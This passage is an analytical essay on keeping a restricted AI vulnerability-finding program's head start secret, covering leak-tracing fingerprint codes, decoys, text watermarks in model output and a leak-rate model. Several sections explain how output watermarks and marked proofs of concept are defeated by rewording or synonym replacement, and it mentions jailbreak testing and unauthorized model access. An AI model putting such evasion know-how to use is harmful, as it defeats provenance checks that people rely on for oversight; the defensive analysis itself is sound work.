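With 200 recipients, three colluders and a 1% chance of a false accusation, *n*/*e* is 20,000. Its natural logarithm is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 10 = 9,000 marks. The developer could put 18 marks in each of 500 documents. Doubling the recipients to 400 raises the total only to 9,900, but doubling the colluders to six instead raises it to 36,000.

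Later work shortened the code. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that about a fifth of the original length is enough for typical error rates, or around 1,800 marks in this example. Part of the saving comes from accepting a higher chance that a guilty recipient escapes. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that improvements had cut the constant from 100 to about 5.35 for large groups of colluders. That would mean roughly 480 marks here, or about one per document, though three colluders are too few for the figure to be reliable. The theoretical minimum in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), which also applies to large groups, would be around 125 marks.

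These totals assume that the colluders leak all 500 documents. If they leak a single report, investigators have only 18 marks, which is enough to identify one careless leaker but far too few to guarantee catching three colluders.

The marking assumption is also much weaker for text than for music or films. A pirate who changes a film at random to destroy hidden marks will usually spoil it. But a language model can reword an entire report, including the passages where the colluders' copies agree, while keeping its technical content, and no code, however long, protects against that.

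Most Glasswing findings don't need an elaborate fingerprinting code, because few people receive them. If only Anthropic, one outside security firm and one maintainer know of a finding, two marks are enough to tell the firm's copy from the maintainer's. Fingerprinting codes are more useful for material that many recipients share, such as instructions for using the model or pooled findings.

### What a developer can mark

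A language model can easily vary the word choices in each recipient's copy of a report. The differences remain when someone copies and pastes the text, and they also show in a photograph of the screen, which access logs would miss. But a summary would lose them, and a technical writer may remove them while tidying up the text.

The developer can also mark a proof of concept. In the earlier example of the program with 64 bytes for a name, any sufficiently long name will trigger the flaw. The developer could therefore give each recipient a proof of concept that sends a name of a different length, from 301 to 500 bytes, filled with different letters. The developer would have to test every variant, because a length that crashes the program on one machine may do nothing on another. Similar details exposed the 2012 Microsoft leak, when Auriemma recognized his own data packet. An attacker who understands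 the flaw can replace such details in minutes, and a model can rewrite the whole proof of concept and test the result.

The flaw itself can't be varied from copy to copy, so every exploit for that program has to send too long a name to the same function. If an attacker reads a report, remembers the idea and writes the exploit from scratch, the exploit won't contain the report's marks.

Delivery times can identify a leaker even if the leaker completely rewrites the finding, because the mark isn't in the text. Suppose the developer sends a finding to half of the recipients on Monday and to the other half on Thursday. If attackers use the flaw on Tuesday, they can't have got it from the second half. Eight findings with a different split each time could in principle single out one of 200 recipients. But attackers often wait before they use a flaw, and the leak behind an attack on Friday could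 have come from either half. The method also shortens the head start by three days for half of the recipients, and the head start lasts only weeks.

Login tokens already work as marks, since each account has its own. If someone uses a stolen token, the developer sees which recipient lost it. The developer can't tell from the token who stole it, but does know which account to close.

### Decoys

A decoy is something false that only a thief would use. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the industrial security company Dragos put fake secrets into about two million prompts for AI models and found breaches at three providers. It also found providers that ignored instructions not to keep the data. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each prompt had its own fake secrets, and attackers tried to use some of them. A secret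 that appears in only one prompt can be traced to the provider that received it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, has since removed three providers.

The same idea works for a store of findings. A developer could place a fake password in each recipient's copy, next to the real reports, and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. Unlike ordinary marks, this can reveal a thief who never publishes anything.

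A decoy finding describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Each recipient might get a report about a different page on a web server that the developer runs as bait. An honest recipient has no reason to attack that server, so a request that follows the false report would show whose copy leaked. This works much less well for software that anyone can download, because a thief can first test the report on a private copy, as the PaperCut attacker did with real flaws, and learn that it's false without setting off an alarm.

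Defenders may also waste time on decoys. If each of 200 recipients gets one false finding and spends four hours on it before giving up, together they lose 800 hours of skilled work. Sending decoys to volunteer maintainers would be worse, since they already get more reports than they can handle and may stop trusting a finder who deliberately sends false ones. The developer can tell one person at each recipient which finding is false, but that person could be the leaker, as when Trenchant put Peter Williams in charge of investigating his own leak. Fake passwords waste much less time, because nobody has to fix them.

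### Watermarks in model output

Developers can also mark text while a model writes it. A language model often has several suitable words to choose from and uses random numbers to pick one. A statistical watermark replaces those numbers with ones computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice a difference, but someone with the key can test whether the words match it more closely than chance would explain.

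*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's report on its textGrain watermark. In the example, a model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold". Under half of the possible keys, the chance of "warm" rises to 70%, and under the other half it falls to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely. One word choice reveals almost nothing about the key, but several hundred can reveal a lot.

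OpenAI's tests, published in October 2026, show that this signal is fragile. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that a detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked texts caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (around 150 words each) and about 95% of 400-token ones. 樊 reports that detection of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Someone who replaces about 75 words in a 300-word report will therefore usually escape detection.

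Other methods may do better. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, reports 91% to 95% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *TTMark* (2026) marks pairs of words instead of single words and reports better resistance to paraphrasing. The tests used different texts and models, so the results don't show which method is the most durable.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, trace part of textGrain's weakness to the way it links the key to each word, through a limited number of random options called columns. OpenAI also limits how strongly the key can influence each word so that the model's answers stay varied, but they found that this limit doesn't by itself make the mark harder to detect. They constructed another watermark that leaves the model just as much freedom and remains detectable in cases where textGrain is not.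 For a long text of *n* tokens, they assume that a share *n*^(−*p*) of the tokens still carries the mark after editing, and that the model has a chance *n*^(−*q*) of choosing something other than its most likely token. Under these assumptions, the basic version of textGrain is detectable only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2. For Gumbel-max, an older method, 2*p* + *q* has to be below 1, which is easier to satisfy.

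Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model picks something other than its most likely token 10% of the time, so *q* is 1/4. With textGrain, roughly 10% of the tokens have to keep the mark, compared with about 3% for Gumbel-max. These percentages are rough because the theory leaves out constant factors, but they show why text is hard to mark when the model has little freedom in wording it.

Exploits have this problem because they are mostly code. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that code carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose, since a different word would often break the program. Comments can carry it, but an attacker can delete them without changing what the exploit does. Anthropic gives no detection rates for code, but OpenAI found substantially lower rates for mathematics, where wording is similarly constrained.

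An ordinary watermark also can't identify which recipient was the source of a leak. It indicates that a certain company's model probably wrote the text, but 200 recipients use the same model. The developer could give each recipient a separate key, or use a multi-bit watermark such as *CertMark* (2026), which hides a number in the text. An eight-bit number would be enough to distinguish 200 recipients.

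Giving each recipient a separate key requires a much stricter test. If investigators check a leaked report against 200 keys, and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one innocent recipient's key seems to match is about 86%. At Mistral's rate of 0.1%, the chance is 18%. Keeping it near 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per check, and a detector that strict will miss more of the leaked reports.

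### How an innocent recipient can look guilty

A perfect match shows whose copy leaked, but someone else may have stolen it from that person. If Mozilla had marked its bug reports in 2015, the stolen ones would have pointed to the employee or volunteer whose password the attacker had, who had leaked nothing on purpose. A match is therefore enough to justify suspending an account at once, but accusing its owner requires further evidence.

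Someone might also forge the marks to frame a competitor. The European Commission (2026) lists difficulty of forgery among its criteria for watermarks, and this criterion matters more for tracing leaks than for labeling AI text. If the watermark key leaked with the findings, the marks would be useless as evidence.

Rediscovery is a more common danger when the only evidence is that a flaw has become known. In the earlier example of 200 recipients with 100 separate findings each, leaks expose an average of 100 of the 20,000 findings within 90 days. At the RAND rate, which is probably too low for popular software, outsiders would independently find about 280 in the same period. A finding that attackers start using is therefore nearly three times as likely to be a rediscovery as a leak, even though only one recipient received it.

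Several findings from the same recipient are much stronger evidence. In this example, each recipient can expect one or two of its 100 findings to be rediscovered, so ten rediscoveries in 90 days would be suspicious. Even then, investigators would have to check whether other people had recently started searching the same software with similar models. An unusual constant or made-up detail that appears in only one recipient's copy is better evidence, because someone who finds the flaw independently has no reason to reproduce it.

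### Deterrence and faster revocation

Marks don't stop anyone from copying a report, but they can discourage people who expect the copy to become public, such as an employee who wants to give it to a journalist. They should have much less effect on someone like Williams, who sold exploits in secret, because a mark helps only if investigators obtain a leaked copy.

Marking copies limits the damage more when a leak is ongoing. Suppose a thief gets into a recipient's account on day 20 of a 63-day window and takes one new finding a day. If nobody traces the leak, the thief has 43 findings by the end. If a marked copy turns up on day 30 and the developer closes the account that day, the thief has about ten, and the developer knows which flaws to fix first.

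As of early December 2026, no AI access program is publicly known to give each recipient an individually marked copy of findings or tools. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for the restricted models Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, including when recipients use them through other companies' clouds. But Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's rules on labeling AI content, and says it can't be traced to a person, an organization or a conversation.

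A developer could still be marking reports secretly by other means. Secret marks are harder to remove, but they can't deter recipients who don't know about them. The developer could get most of both benefits by telling recipients that their copies differ but not how.

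## How much of the head start remains

Even with marked copies and fast revocation, some secrets will leak, so a 90-day defender-only window gives defenders fewer than 90 protected days on average. The loss depends on how often leaks happen and what leaks.

### A model with a constant leak rate

The simplest model assumes a constant leak rate *L*, the chance per day that the secrecy ends if it has lasted until then. The chance that it survives to day *t* is e^(−*Lt*). Adding up this chance over a window of *W* days gives the average number of protected days:

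```
(1 − e^(−LW)) / L
```

Suppose again that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking in a year. With 50 recipients, the combined rate is 50 × 2% ÷ 365, or about 0.27% a day, and about 80 protected days of a 90-day window remain on average. With 200 recipients, the rate is 1.1% a day and about 57 days remain.

Outsiders can also end the advantage by reaching the same capability on their own. If they have a 1% chance of doing so each day, the combined daily rate with 200 recipients is 2.1%, and about 40 days remain. The rates add because either event is enough to end the advantage. Each day, there is a 98.9% chance that no recipient ends it and a 99% chance that outsiders don't, so the chance that it lasts the day is the product of the two, 97.9%.

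| Assumed risks | Leak rate per day | Average protected days out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recipients | 0.27% | 80 |
| 200 recipients | 1.1% | 57 |
| 50 recipients, and outsiders at 1% a day | 1.3% | 54 |
| 200 recipients, and outsiders at 1% a day | 2.1% | 40 |

These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured either risk. Outcomes also vary widely around the averages. With 200 recipients and no outside competition, defenders have a 37% chance of keeping all 90 days. If a leak occurs within those 90 days, it comes after about 38 days on average.

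At 2.1% a day, doubling the window from 90 to 180 days adds only about six protected days on average, and no window can average more than 48. A developer facing that rate would gain more by getting flaws fixed sooner.

The daily risk of losing the head start is unlikely to be constant. Outsiders become more likely to catch up as their models improve, while mistakes in setting up access are most likely at the start. This timing strongly affects how many protected days remain. A steady 1% daily risk from outsiders alone leaves 59 protected days out of 90. If the same total risk falls entirely in the last 30 days, at 3% a day, 80 days remain. If it falls entirely in the first 30 days, 44 remain.

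Adding the rates also assumes the risks are independent, which is wrong if many recipients depend on the same supplier. Patches don't arrive at random either, because maintainers choose when to release them.

### Why one number is not enough

In the formula, the head start ends at the first leak, whatever that leak contains. But a leak can eliminate the defenders' whole advantage or only their advantage on one flaw.

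| Leak | Share of the advantage lost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| One finding | One flaw | Yes, on machines that install a fix before an attack |
| One recipient's findings | 0.5%, if 200 recipients hold equal numbers | Yes, but many fixes take longer than one |
| Access to the model | All of it to one intruder, while the access lasts | The developer can end the access but can't recover what the intruder copied |
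| The model's weights | All exclusivity from then on | No |

A rival that builds an equally capable model has the same effect as a thief who takes the weights.

Suppose a 90-day window has an average of one leak of a single recipient's findings, which removes 0.5% of the advantage. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that an intruder uses the model for 14 days, or 16% of the window, and a 1% chance that someone steals the weights halfway through. The average loss is then 0.5% + 1.6% + 0.5%, or about 2.6%. With about one leak per window, the simple formula gives a loss of 37%.

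The lower figure is probably too optimistic because it treats all findings as equally valuable, and an intruder with 14 days of access could leave with exploits that work for months. But the figure does show that a leak early in the window needn't ruin the rest of it.

For an individual finding, the patch usually shortens the head start more than leaks do. In the image-library example, the attacker had an exploit on day 34 because the maintainers had published a fix on day 31. Adding a 2% yearly chance of a leak and RAND's 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery shortens those 34 days by less than three hours on average. Even a rediscovery rate ten times as high would shorten them by only about a day on average.

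### The leaks during Glasswing's 63 days

With 50 recipients for the first 56 days and 200 for the last seven, the formula gives Glasswing about 58 protected days out of 63 at the assumed 2%. Adding the 1% daily risk from outsiders lowers that to 43. The known events can be compared with these figures, counting 7 April as day 0.

| Day | Event | What it cost | What it did not cost, as far as is known |
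|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | The press finds the draft announcement | 12 days' notice that the capability existed | Any finding |
| 0 to at least 14 | A Discord group uses Mythos Preview | Exclusive access | Any finding, and no attack followed |
| 15 to 59 | Alleged mass copying of Claude's answers | Probably some help to a rival model | Mythos Preview's own abilities |
| 30 | Reported start of attacks on Ghost | More than 700 affected websites | A secret, since the fix was already public |
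| By 45 | Maintainers patch 97 open-source findings | The secrecy of those flaws | The other findings |

The simple formula is too harsh on Glasswing. It gives no protected days because the Discord group gained access on day 0, but nobody has connected the group's use of the model to an attack. At most 49 of the 63 days remain if every day of outside use counts as lost, and all 63 remain if only known hostile use counts. Neither figure accounts for undetected intruders.

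The attacks on the publishing software Ghost did the most visible damage, but they didn't depend on a leak from Glasswing. According to Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks*, Ghost's developers fixed the flaw in February, and the first observed attacks came on 7 May. Attackers used the flaw to read websites' administrator keys, then added malicious code to the sites' articles. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports that the victims included universities and security companies.

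The attacks may have begun in May, or as early as 27 February according to the security company SentinelOne, which CybelAngel's *CVE-2026-26980* cites. Both dates are after the fix came out. If the May date is right, the hijacked sites had gone more than two months without installing it. Anthropic's public ledger has a report on the same flaw, *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026), but Anthropic created it on 29 March, when Ghost's users already had the fix.

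Outsiders were also making their own progress. On 11 May, day 34, Google announced that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group planned to attack many targets, but mistakes in its code probably interfered. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attacks. The exploit has no known connection to Glasswing, and exploiting one flaw of this kind falls far short of Mythos Preview's range of capabilities. But this case shows that the model's daily risk from outsiders was above zero.

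The 63 days also had no clear end, because what the public gained on the last day depended on how well Fable 5's classifiers worked. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on any request. But Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. The US order then kept Fable 5 from the public between days 66 and 85.

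### The dispute over a leaky window

Supporters of early access argue that it helps even when secrecy fails, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, whether or not attackers know about the flaw. In May, Anthropic reported that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. VulnCheck is otherwise scathing about Glasswing, but its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) concludes that giving defenders better models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

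The opposing argument is that a burst of patches gives attackers a list of flaws to use against everyone who updates slowly. One release from Palo Alto Networks did contain more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing for some time. Nine days after the launch, deSouza (2026) warned in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that the move to AI-hardened software "creates a critical window of risk". Anthropic concedes much of this and wrote in May that a period of fast discovery and slow patching "presents new risks".

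The two sides therefore disagree mainly about speed. Early fixes clearly help if defenders patch real machines faster than attackers learn to exploit the flaws.

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding and using a flaw if nobody fixes it. Every machine would be vulnerable, so the average exposed share is 10%. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw and raises the chance of an attack to 30%. If a quarter of machines still lack the fix when the exploit is ready, the average exposed share falls to 7.5% (30% × 25%). If half still lack it, the average rises to 15%, so the fix has increased exposure for now. In general, a fix reduces exposure if it cuts the number of vulnerable machines by a larger factor than it raises the chance of an attack.

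In the first case, the slow quarter's risk rises from 10% to 30%, even though the average risk falls. This helps explain why a security company and a hospital with old equipment can reach opposite conclusions about the same patch.

### What the attack data from 2026 show

If patches were helping attackers on a large scale, the number of flaws attackers exploit should have risen along with the number of fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) tests something close to this and covers January 2025 to August 2026. VulnCheck's report covers the first half of 2026 and uses a broader count, a third of which comes from website publishing software such as WordPress and its plugins.

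| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Google: exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Google: exploited flaws that it rates high risk | 28 in 12 months | 75 in 8 months |
| VulnCheck: flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 | About 200 |
| VulnCheck: share exploited on or before publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |

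Google's figures give the skeptics some support. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers used 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's report, as quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited N-days a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026.

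But N-days account for only about 60% of the increase. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. Without August, their monthly average for 2026 would be about nine, close to the 2025 level. If August was the start of a trend, the balance between patched and unknown flaws could soon change.

Google also calls it only "possible" that attackers use AI to compare software versions and build exploits faster. High-risk attacks may have risen partly because there were more high-risk flaws to exploit. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

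In VulnCheck's data, however, the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous half-year. The faster median is weaker evidence of faster attackers than it seems, because an increase in new flaws lowers the typical age of the flaws available to attack. VulnCheck warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces months later, so its 2026 numbers will grow. Its data also end in June, before the jump that Google saw in August.

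Google and VulnCheck both find that attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Google puts the share at 0.23%. VulnCheck compares newly exploited flaws of any age with newly published ones and gets 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Disclosure counts exaggerate the danger. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) illustrates this with the Linux kernel. About 5,000 of the year's entries mention the kernel, but Google did not see attackers use any of them as a zero-day.

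So far, attackers don't seem to prefer flaws found by AI. VulnCheck found attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as its rate for all flaws. AI-found flaws might still be more attractive targets, since half of those that Google identified let an outsider run code, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of that difference to where researchers point their tools.

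Averages don't protect an organization whose software is attacked sooner than most. An AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and the company fixed it in early February. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend. They are still a good test of the condition, and organizations that update slowly fail it. A company that took 43 days to install the fix, the median in Verizon's data, would have been exposed to these attacks for 39 days. VulnCheck notes that US guidance now calls for installing the most urgent fixes within three days, which would have been just fast enough.

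Neither dataset can settle the dispute, because both count flaws rather than the machines attackers broke into. Google's numbers also cover only the attacks it tracks. The rise in disclosures began before Glasswing, so Glasswing's fixes can't explain all of the rise. A better test would measure, for each fixed flaw, the share of machines still unpatched on the day of the first attack.

The available data suggest that early fixes are better for most organizations, since attacks have not increased as fast as patches in VulnCheck's data and remain rare in Google's. The risk is to organizations that take weeks to update internet-facing systems. Alspach found in October that progress since Mythos had varied greatly between companies. An early fix leaves a slow company worse off only if attackers would otherwise have missed the flaw until the company had installed the update, which becomes less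 likely every month as models improve.
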